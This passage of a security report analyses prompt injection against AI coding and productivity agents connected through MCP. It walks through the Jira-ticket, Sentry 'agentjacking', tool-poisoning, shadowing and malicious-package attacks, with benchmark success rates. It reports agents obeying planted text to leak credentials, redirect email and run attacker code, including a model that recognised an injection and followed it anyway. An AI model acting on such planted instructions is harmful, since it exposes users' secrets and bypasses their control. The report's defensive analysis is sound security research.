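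Two months later researchers at Zenity, another security company, used a Jira ticket to attack a developer who had nothing to do with customer support. Some companies automatically turn customers' emails into Jira tickets for their developers. The researchers planted text in such a ticket and had the developer work on it with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, connected to Jira through MCP. The agent collected secrets from the developer's files and sent them out. Cursor replied that the risk was known and advised its users to review MCP servers before installing them and to prefer those with trusted content. The advice is sensible, but a developer who reviews the Jira server will find a well-made program from a reputable company. The malicious text is in the tickets, and their contents depend on a forwarding rule that someone in another department may have set up years ago.

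Issue trackers for public software projects are similarly open. Anyone with a free account can normally open an issue in a public GitHub repository, and researchers used such an issue to get an agent to leak data from private repositories through GitHub's MCP server.

A company can make customers sign in before they open a ticket. This discourages casual abuse and gives the company a name to follow up, but a customer with an account is still an outsider. An internal help desk gains more from requiring sign-in, because it can admit only employees and because many such desks accept email from any address without anyone having decided that they should.

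### Error reports and logs

Outsiders can write to error monitoring services such as Sentry, even though these look like the most internal of the systems because their reports appear to come from the company's own programs. Sentry, which is widely used, collects reports from software that has failed. If a web page breaks in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a description of the error along with a key, called a DSN, that identifies the project the report belongs to. The page runs on the visitor's computer, so the visitor can find the key in its code. Sentry designed the key to be public, as the software vendor Hyrax (2026) points out. Anyone who has it can send an error report without anyone at the company approving it.

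In June 2026 the security company Tenet published an attack that uses this, called "agentjacking". Tenet's researchers submitted a fake error report containing what looked like instructions for fixing the error. When a developer's coding agent retrieved the report through Sentry's MCP server, the agent ran the suggested command, which downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. A real attacker's package could have done anything the developer's account allowed. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines.

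Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. The keys are public by design, so this count of possible targets gives little indication of how many let an agent read their error reports. Hackread also reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which is more worrying because the attack reached beyond the researchers' own machines. Tenet gives a success rate of 85%. These are a security company's own figures about a danger it discovered and named, and independent replication would be welcome.

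Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific string, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. Sentry declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible" at the platform level. The filter blocks Tenet's demonstration and exact copies of it, but a reworded report gets through.

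Sentry is mostly right about the root cause. Visitors' browsers have to be able to report errors without logging in, and a replacement key would be just as visible as the old one. A secret key wouldn't entirely solve the problem either. If a customer types a sentence into an order form and the form crashes, the genuine error report may well include that sentence, because the developer needs to know what input caused the crash. Visitors can also put text in ordinary web server logs, because they can choose the URL they request and the browser name they send, and the logs record both.

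But Sentry's argument applies better to collecting reports than to the MCP server that passes them to agents. The server could leave out free text unless a developer asks for it, or return only the type of error and the line of code where it occurred. Either change would make the agent less useful for debugging, which Sentry's customers might not like. Companies can also keep keys out of public code if the programs that use them run only on the companies' own machines.

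Tenet warned that firewalls and the security software on employees' computers may struggle to notice the attack. The report arrives through a channel meant for reports, and the developer's own agent runs a command on the developer's own computer, as it does all day, so the attacker never has to break in. Hyrax argues that the same weakness exists wherever an MCP integration returns text from a source the public can write to, and names issue trackers, ticketing systems, documentation platforms and automated build logs. It cites no incidents for these, though the Jira demonstrations provide evidence for tickets. The claim about build logs rests only on reasoning, but the reasoning is sound, since a stranger who proposes a change to a public project can often make the build print text of their choosing.

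### Text written inside the company

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and asking for help running it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt contained an instruction, placed among routine setup steps, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. This was direct prompt injection, because the instruction came from the user.

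Staff then posted the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a canary to the thread, a distinctive string that would show up if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent did. We can't assume the 24 out of 25 result applies here, since an agent that finds the prompt in a conversation has no user asking it to run it. But for a while, a working attack was in a channel that internal agents could read. Security staff had put it there, no outsider had gained access to Slack, and every message in the thread had an employee's name on it.

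Text from outsiders often reaches internal documents through ordinary work. Suppose a customer writes a complaint, and the support desk opens a ticket that names the customer as its author. An engineer pastes two paragraphs of it into Slack, where they appear under the engineer's name. An agent then summarises the channel for the weekly report, and someone copies the report to the wiki. When a colleague's agent opens the wiki page, it finds an internal document by a known author. If the complaint contained an instruction, the page may still contain it, and each time the text was copied, the software replaced the author's name with a more trustworthy one.

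Forwarding also bypasses barriers that depend on the sender. Google's known-sender setting allows invitations from everyone in the user's organisation, so a colleague who forwards a vendor's invitation can put the vendor's text on the user's calendar even when the setting would block the same invitation from the vendor.

Summaries are less predictable than copies. A model that condenses a complaint to "customer reports a late delivery" removes any instruction planted in it, but a model may also repeat the instruction, for example because it was written to look like the most important point. Anthropic sees both possibilities in systems where one agent passes work to sub-agents. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading the untrusted text and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more because it came from "us", an attacker who can influence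 that output has more influence over the main agent than they would through an ordinary tool result. The attack on Gemini worked in a similar way. The orchestrator never read the calendar itself and took the planted title from the calendar agent's output.

Many agents keep notes between sessions. An instruction that gets into these notes, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, can outlast the email or ticket it came from and affect later sessions. Nassi and colleagues treat Gemini's store of saved information as a separate target for this reason. Outsiders can influence the notes even though they can't open them, because the agent writes them after reading what outsiders sent.

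To learn who can write in a system, a company therefore has to check more than who can log in. If people or programs regularly copy free text from one system into another, everyone who can write in the first can also write in the second. A Slack channel that receives Sentry's alerts may contain text from any visitor to the website, and a wiki page that an agent fills from support tickets contains text from the company's customers. The original writers lose this access only when the text is reduced to fixed fields or a person rewrites it in their own words.

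Automatic copying is fairly easy to trace because someone had to set it up, and the settings usually still show it. Copying by hand leaves few traces, and no company will stop its employees from quoting customers. But a company can judge a system by where its text comes from rather than by who is allowed to log in.

### Outside writers and barriers compared

The barriers in the table concern only how text gets into each system.

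| Integration | Outside writers | Default barrier | Setting that narrows access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | Anyone who knows the user's email address | None under "From everyone", earlier contact under "Only if the sender is known"; accounts of the default differ | Events appear only after the user responds by email; administrators can limit employees' choices |
| Google Drive | Anyone who knows the user's email address, and outsiders who can edit or comment on the company's files | None for sharing, though the agent still has to find the file | Administrators' limits on outside sharing; a server restricted to chosen folders |
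| Support desk | Customers and anyone else who can reach the form or email address | Usually none | Sign-in before opening a ticket; employees only on internal desks |
| Public issue tracker | Anyone with an account on the service | A free account | Limits on who can open issues and comment |
| Sentry and other error logs | Anyone who finds a public key, and anyone whose input ends up in an error report | None | Private keys for programs that run only on the company's machines; no setting closes the route through public web pages |
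| Internal chat and wikis | Guests, and outsiders whose text employees or programs copy in | A login for direct writing, none for copied text | Limits on guests and automatic copying; a list of channels and pages that agents may read |

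## How often models obey instructions planted in tool results

An outsider who gets text into a ticket or an error report still needs an agent to obey it. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. Tenet's fake error reports had a rate of 85%. In OpenAI's own tests, about one in five hundred automated attacks succeeded against its newest flagship model. The two figures are compatible because Tenet measured a text it had designed to succeed, while OpenAI averaged over many texts, most of which failed. A company under attack will probably face texts more like Tenet's, because an attacker has no reason to send one that failed in testing.

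### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

A test that allows one attempt per scenario shows how often a single planted text works. Other tests count a scenario as lost if any of ten, fifteen or a hundred attempts succeeds. That is closer to the position of someone who can send another calendar invitation tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

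$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The probability that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan, in which a single "very strong" attack got past Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be about 38% and 99%. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. Independent attempts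 at that rate would be practically certain to succeed at least once in 200 tries, but Anthropic measured 78.6%.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts now succeeds in only 43% of scenarios, because extra attempts don't help in the half where none can work. Putting the average rate into the formula gives too high an answer whenever scenarios differ in difficulty. Attempts also resemble one another, and a model that has learned to ignore a certain trick will probably ignore variations of it too.

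An adaptive attacker breaks independence in the other direction. The attacker watches how the agent or its defences respond and changes the text accordingly, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. An outsider who plants text in a company's ticket queue can't see how the agent reacts there, but can often subscribe to the same agent, connect it to their own ticket queue and practise on it. The company then receives only the final version, and its logs show a single attempt. A low success rate on a fixed list of texts therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

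### The newest developer figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, describes two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the first, the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write them. They succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time on average, compared with 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The second test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its attack contests in early 2026. These covered coding, computer use and tool use, with goals such as stealing or destroying data. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, which had its safeguards switched on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

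OpenAI no longer runs the test closest to this report's subject. Earlier system cards had a separate injection test called "Connectors", the name ChatGPT has used for its links to services such as mail and cloud drives. OpenAI dropped it, along with a test of search and function calls, because recent models resisted the attacks in both tests so well that the scores no longer distinguished between models. A company that wants to know how often models obey text planted in a drive or a ticketing system is left with one Gray Swan figure that combines tool use with coding and computer use.

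According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The card's summary also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The results for Opus 5, released in July, therefore give only a rough idea of how often attacks on the newer model succeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another developer, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

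Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly produce no successes. They are not a random sample, because they can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

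The latest results are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive jobs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's biggest models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Anthropic ran most of these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Companies often choose small models to sort tickets and read logs because they are cheap, so these results may matter more to them than the results for Anthropic's biggest models.

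Opus 4.6 was also most vulnerable in graphical interfaces. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against it failed, even without safeguards. An agent that reads tickets through MCP receives text rather than a screen to interpret, so the combined benchmark figures may overstate how often it would obey planted instructions. But a restricted coding environment also differs from a support desk, and the agents in the graphical tests had more freedom to act.

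Google disclosed less about Gemini 3. VentureBeat found that the model's card described greater resistance to prompt injection than earlier models had, but gave no absolute attack success rates for different settings or for repeated attempts. Customers therefore can't tell from the card how often the model fails.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least five published success rates, which range from almost zero to more than half.

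| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate means | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct attacks | Average over attacks | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-Red, attacks in outside content | Average over attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | At least one success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | At least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
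| Message board with planted instructions | Runs in which the agent found the board and carried out the unauthorised action | 52% | OpenAI |

The first two rates, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), show that the same model and attacker can produce results that differ by a factor of about 75, depending on where the text arrives. The two Gray Swan rates differ because OpenAI and Anthropic used different selections of attacks. In the last test, OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task and a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. OpenAI classes this as unintended communication between agents, not prompt injection, but it also tests whether an agent obeys text planted by an outsider. Astra carried out none of the unauthorised actions, while GPT-6 Sol,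 a cheaper model in the same family, did so in 11% of the runs in which it found the board.

The models' ranking can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's automated tests, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), had lower rates than Sol, but on the benchmark that Schneier quotes, they were less robust than Sol.

In one large, independent public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user, a stricter condition than most tests set. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, compared with 4.7% for a single strong attack in Gray Swan's test. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The organisers found attack strategies that worked in about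 half of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can reuse one strategy against many targets.

How often a model obeys planted instructions depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model. OpenAI let GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of environments, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Rates from human competitions may therefore underestimate how often attackers with good automated tools would succeed, though few real attackers have anything like GPT-Red at present.

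AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Anyone can repeat a test on it, but developers can also see the test cases. If a model rarely obeys the planted instructions, that shows the model or its defence handles known attacks, but it is little evidence of how either would handle an attacker who has also read the benchmark. Researchers can still use AgentDojo to compare two defences under identical conditions.

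Results are much safer to compare within one test than across tests. The drop from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra is decent evidence that Astra resists injection better. In Anthropic's card, Sol's 20.0% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from the same benchmark, so they probably reflect a real difference, although Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, chose to publish them. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

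### Maloyan and Namiot's comparison of MCP with direct calls

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure the protocol itself in *Breaking the Protocol*, whereas all of the tests above measure models. They concluded that MCP "amplifies attack success rates by 23–41%" compared with equivalent integrations that don't use it. They collected 847 attack scenarios, adapting 312 from the InjecAgent benchmark and 398 from AgentDojo and writing 137 themselves. They ran these with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on five MCP servers: one each for files, Git, a database and Slack, and a fifth that they built to misbehave. For comparison, they gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, with the same planted texts and prompting.

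The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Type of attack | Direct calls | Through MCP | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | – | – |
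| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The "23–41%" is therefore a range of percentage points, rounded down. The relative increases are much larger, and the overall rate doubles. The range also omits the smallest of the three differences, 16.6 points, which is for the attack most like a planted calendar note. Elsewhere in the paper, Maloyan and Namiot compare their results with the published scores of earlier benchmarks and put the increase at 7 to 15 points. That comparison is even weaker, because those scores came from other models and measured different things.

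Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how they weighted the overall MCP rate of 52.8%. The overall baseline of 26.4% is the plain average of the three rates above it, but the plain average of the same three MCP rates would be 53.7%, and of all four, 57.1%. The fourth rate is for attacks through sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host's model to write something. A malicious server can use it to present its own words as the user's. These attacks have no counterpart among direct calls, so they can't count towards a difference between MCP and direct calls.

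A larger doubt is what the experiment varied. The model receives only what the host puts in its context, so if the tools, planted texts and prompts were really identical, it should have obeyed equally often in both conditions. The gaps are too large to be chance with this many scenarios, so something in the context must have differed. It could have been how the host labelled the results, how many tools it listed or what text the servers added around the results. The paper doesn't separate these possibilities. A different host might produce a smaller gap or none, and a badly written direct integration might be as vulnerable as MCP.

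The experiment gives some support to the narrower claim that connecting more servers makes attacks more likely to succeed. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single attacker-controlled server and 78.3% of the time with five servers, one of them attacker-controlled. This fits the way a host gathers text from all its servers into one context. But the models date from 2024, and newer models would probably have much lower rates in both conditions. The results suggest that certain MCP set-ups left three older models easier to hijack than certain direct integrations did, although they don't show that the protocol itself adds a fixed amount of risk.

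Maloyan and Namiot also propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which servers carry certificates, sign their messages and need the user's permission before data moves between them. They report that it cuts the overall rate to 12.4%. For attacks that spread between servers, they report a rate of 8.7%, the same as they measured for strict isolation, which let the agent finish only 61.8% of its tasks. Asking the user's permission, which is AttestMCP's default, gave 31.7% in the same comparison, with 87.4% of tasks finished. They do not reconcile the 8.7% and 31.7% figures. They acknowledge that most of the remaining attacks come through content that a legitimate server fetched in normal use. Certificates identify the server that sent this content but do not remove instructions planted in it.

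### Training against injection

In adversarial training, a developer has an attacker write planted texts for realistic tasks, lets the model attempt the tasks, and then adjusts the model so that it finishes the work and ignores the planted text. OpenAI uses GPT-Red as the attacker because it can produce far more attacks than human testers could write. The goal has to include finishing the work, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything its tools return or by refusing to do anything. OpenAI suspects a milder form of this in GPT-6 Luna, its smallest new model, because some of the model's good scores on another kind of attack may come from a general tendency to refuse.

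Astra's results suggest that the training works, and that it works best against GPT-Red, the attacker Astra trained with. Astra's attack success rate is about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on GPT-Red's attacks, and about a third on Gray Swan's, which came from outside OpenAI. The two tests count attempts differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but the wide gap between them is consistent with part of the improvement being specific to GPT-Red's style. The rest seems to carry over to other attackers, and the reduction on Gray Swan's attacks is still substantial.

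### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that looks for attacks. It can read a tool result before the agent does, or check the action the agent proposes. If it finds something suspicious, the host can remove the text, block the action or ask the user. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes both kinds of detector. PromptGuard 2 classifies incoming text, and AlignmentCheck audits the agent's behaviour. According to VentureBeat, the two together reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

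Safeguards can reduce the attack success rate much less when the attacker is persistent. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of about 27%. This comparison involves different safeguards and models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. Still, a detector would plausibly do best against a fixed list of texts, because an attacker who can see what gets blocked can look for wordings that get through.

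False alarms are the other limit, and success rates don't show them. Suppose that a company's agents receive 1 million tool results in a month, of which 10 contain planted instructions. A detector catches 99% of malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will then catch about 10 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

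Only one alarm in a thousand is real. A security team that investigates each one will soon stop taking them seriously. If the host automatically blocks every flagged result, nobody has to read the alarms, but the false ones interrupt ordinary work. An agent that makes 50 tool calls per task would hit at least one false alarm in about 39% of tasks, by the same formula that describes repeated attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless result in 100,000.

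A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 100 if the host acted only when both agreed and their mistakes were independent. The mistakes, like repeated attacks, probably wouldn't be independent. For example, a customer's email that says "please forward this to your manager" contains a real instruction, so both detectors are likely to flag it.

The share of false alarms also depends on where the company puts the detector. If 1 in 100 messages to a public support form were malicious, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On a calendar that holds only colleagues' meetings, almost all of its alarms would be false.

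## Servers that are malicious or flawed

Most of the attacks so far used an honest server to deliver instructions planted by an outsider. A server can also be malicious or flawed itself. A malicious author may put instructions in a tool's description or write code that steals data, and an honest author may leave a vulnerability that planted text can exploit. Training a model to resist planted instructions helps against malicious descriptions, but not against a mail tool that sends each message correctly and then sends a copy to someone else.

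### Instructions in a tool description

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description, which the server's author controls. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor. Its researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra text field. In the description, they instructed the agent to read two private files on the user's computer and put their contents in that field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed the instructions. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes their credentials. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the field's full contents.

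A tool's description stays in the model's context while the server is connected, and the model has to follow it to some extent to use the tool. Limiting a tool's output to fixed fields, such as a single number from a thermometer, keeps third parties' instructions out of its results but doesn't restrict what the tool's author writes in the description.

A malicious tool can change an agent's behavior without being called. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a legitimate mail server and to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about how to send mail. When the user asked the agent to email a specific recipient, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. A log of the tool calls would show only the legitimate mail tool. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing. It works because the host puts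 every server's tool descriptions into one context, so isolating the servers from one another doesn't prevent it.

Servers can also interfere with each other through a fault in the host. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Three other hosts handled this correctly. Shared names are common, and 379 of the tools in the paper's collection were called "add".

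### Descriptions changed after approval

Reading a server's tool descriptions before approving it may not protect a user, because the server can send different descriptions the next time the host requests them. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a separate malicious server. The malicious server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. When the server started a second time, it supplied a new description containing instructions about the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The host didn't tell the user that the description had changed.

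From then on, when the user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number and included the user's chat history. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the messages were sent from the user's own account. The user still had to approve each message, but the approval dialog showed an unfamiliar number and only the start of the text. Invariant Labs reports that the attack worked but gives no success rate.

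Two days later, the researchers got a similar result without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message with planted instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after it listed recent chats. This attack took more work than the first, and the researchers suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

A host can detect a changed description by storing a hash of the approved text, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the text does. If the hashes don't match, the host can block the tool until someone reviews it. This check takes little compute and doesn't require interpreting the text, but it can't detect a description that was malicious from the start. Developers of legitimate servers also revise their descriptions, so a user who sees the warning every week will probably stop reading it.

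### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., August 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. It added one poisoned tool at a time to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total, then gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it proposed. An attack succeeded if the model proposed using a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The paper tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering), which made 20 settings. The average attack success rate across these settings was 36.5%.

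The most successful attacks changed one argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks meant to make the agent take an unrelated action succeeded less often. An altered argument is probably harder for the model to notice because the call still fits the request. Models almost never refused openly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

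Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this. Enabling it raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8% and had a similar effect on the other three Qwen3 models. The evidence on model size is weaker, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a lower rate than the 8-billion one, and the largest had a lower rate than the 32-billion one.

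The later measurement comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a paper for a workshop in November 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, stop any attacks when passing tool descriptions from the MCP server to the model. They tested 11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's plain programming interface for comparison, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a usable result.

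In each run, the agent had an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a fake secret. The tools really ran, and a web server set up for the test recorded anything the agent sent out. The malicious instructions were in a tool's main description in just over half of the scenarios, and in places such as tool results and argument descriptions in the rest. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

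| | MCPTox | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, in 20 settings | 18 |
| Tools | Lists from 45 real servers plus a poisoned tool | One honest and one malicious server, run through 12 configurations |
| What counts as success | The model proposes the harmful call | The agent issues the harmful call, or the researchers' web server receives a request |
| Average rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
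| Range across models | 5.1% to 72.8% | 0.4% to 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tested in both | 70.9% | 3.6% |

The last row shows why the lower average shouldn't be read as progress. DeepSeek-R1 looks twenty times safer in the second test, but it is the same model, and the two tests used different attacks and standards of success. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often each model completed its tasks when it wasn't under attack. A model that often fails to use its tools will rarely carry out an attack with them, so the 3.6% may reflect such failures as much as resistance to attack.

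Comparisons within the newer test are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 14.5% and 12.5%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were all below 2%. Newer models are not automatically safer, however, since Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. The attacks used published techniques, so some models' training may have included similar ones. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed the instruction anyway.

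Of the 2,113 successful attacks, only 255 delivered the secret to the researchers' web server, and another 487 contacted it without the secret. In about half of all the successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call but sent nothing on. But a real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained. The user might not notice, either. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can complete the user's task normally and still make an extra call that discloses the conversation.

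### Frameworks, hosts and scanners

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checks what a tool description contains. In nine of the 12 configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI, which does not load two tools with the same name and so blocked 14 of the scenarios. It was 4.6% for AG2, because the way it runs tools rarely let the agent complete an outgoing call. Neither framework's developers designed these features to stop poisoned descriptions. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

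Finished applications may differ more than the libraries do. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients and found that five didn't check descriptions before passing them on. They argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment shows that clients differ, but it can't establish their claim because six of the seven clients used the same model. In Li and Gao's tests, a poisoned description led GPT-4o to misuse the host's own tools in four of five runs in Cursor and one of five in Windsurf, another code editor. Five runs each are too few for a precise comparison, but the host probably makes some difference.

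It's also unclear whether a tool description is a better place for an attack than a tool result. Invariant Labs found descriptions easier to use, whereas Li and Gao had more success with false error messages indicating that the model had missed a step. Wang and colleagues took instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in descriptions, where almost none worked. An attacker has to write for the place where the text will appear, so a low success rate for text written for another place is weak evidence of how well attacks work in either descriptions or results.

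A host or a company can scan descriptions for suspicious instructions before a model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded content and unusual length. It flagged 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine recommended another tool, which is normal for a description. Some of the attacks it missed weren't in descriptions. A person could review nine flagged descriptions in an afternoon. False alarms are also less of a burden here than for a detector that reads every tool result, because the scanner only has to run when a description is new or has changed.

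### Hostile suppliers

Postmark is a service for sending email, and its owner ActiveCampaign publishes an MCP server for it on GitHub. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to SC Media, the first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this version was released on 17 September 2025 and that the developer later deleted the package.

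The security company Koi discovered the change when its automated checks flagged the new version's behaviour. It called the server "the world's first sighting of a real world malicious MCP server". Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, which doesn't measure how many people sent mail through the hostile version.

The attack didn't depend on the model. When a user asked for an email, the agent called the right tool with the right recipient, and the server added the copy afterwards. A dialog displaying every argument in full would not have revealed the copy. A hash of the description would have helped only if the developer had changed the description as well as the code.

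Pinning the package version would have protected people who were already using a clean one, but many users don't pin versions. Li and Gao point out that `npx`, a command people often use to start local servers, automatically fetches the latest version from npm. A server's developer can therefore change what runs on users' computers without the users deciding to update. Users of a remote server have no version to pin, because its operator can replace the code at any time.

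### Public registries

People find MCP servers through public registries. Li and Gao studied six of these and found no meaningful vetting of the servers they list. In the summer of 2025, they collected 67,057 entries from mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm. The number of distinct servers is smaller because some appear in several registries. On Smithery, 70% of the entries offered no tools, which even a basic check would have caught.

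Four of the registries are only indexes that link to a server's code, nearly always on GitHub. Control of the code can pass to someone else while the registry entry stays the same. If a developer deletes a GitHub account, someone else can register its name after 90 days and put a new project at the old address. Li and Gao found 212 entries that could be taken over this way.

Another 304 entries pointed to GitHub accounts that had been renamed. These links still work because GitHub redirects visitors to the new address. But if someone else registers the old account name and creates a project there with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and visitors get that person's code. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the entries in the four indexes. Li and Gao checked that the account names were available, but they don't report that anyone had used them to take over a server.

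Some developers also accidentally left their own credentials in the sample settings they published for their servers on mcp.so. Among 5,659 samples, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked. Depending on its permissions, such a token could let an attacker add code to an honest developer's server, and users would receive that code as an ordinary update.

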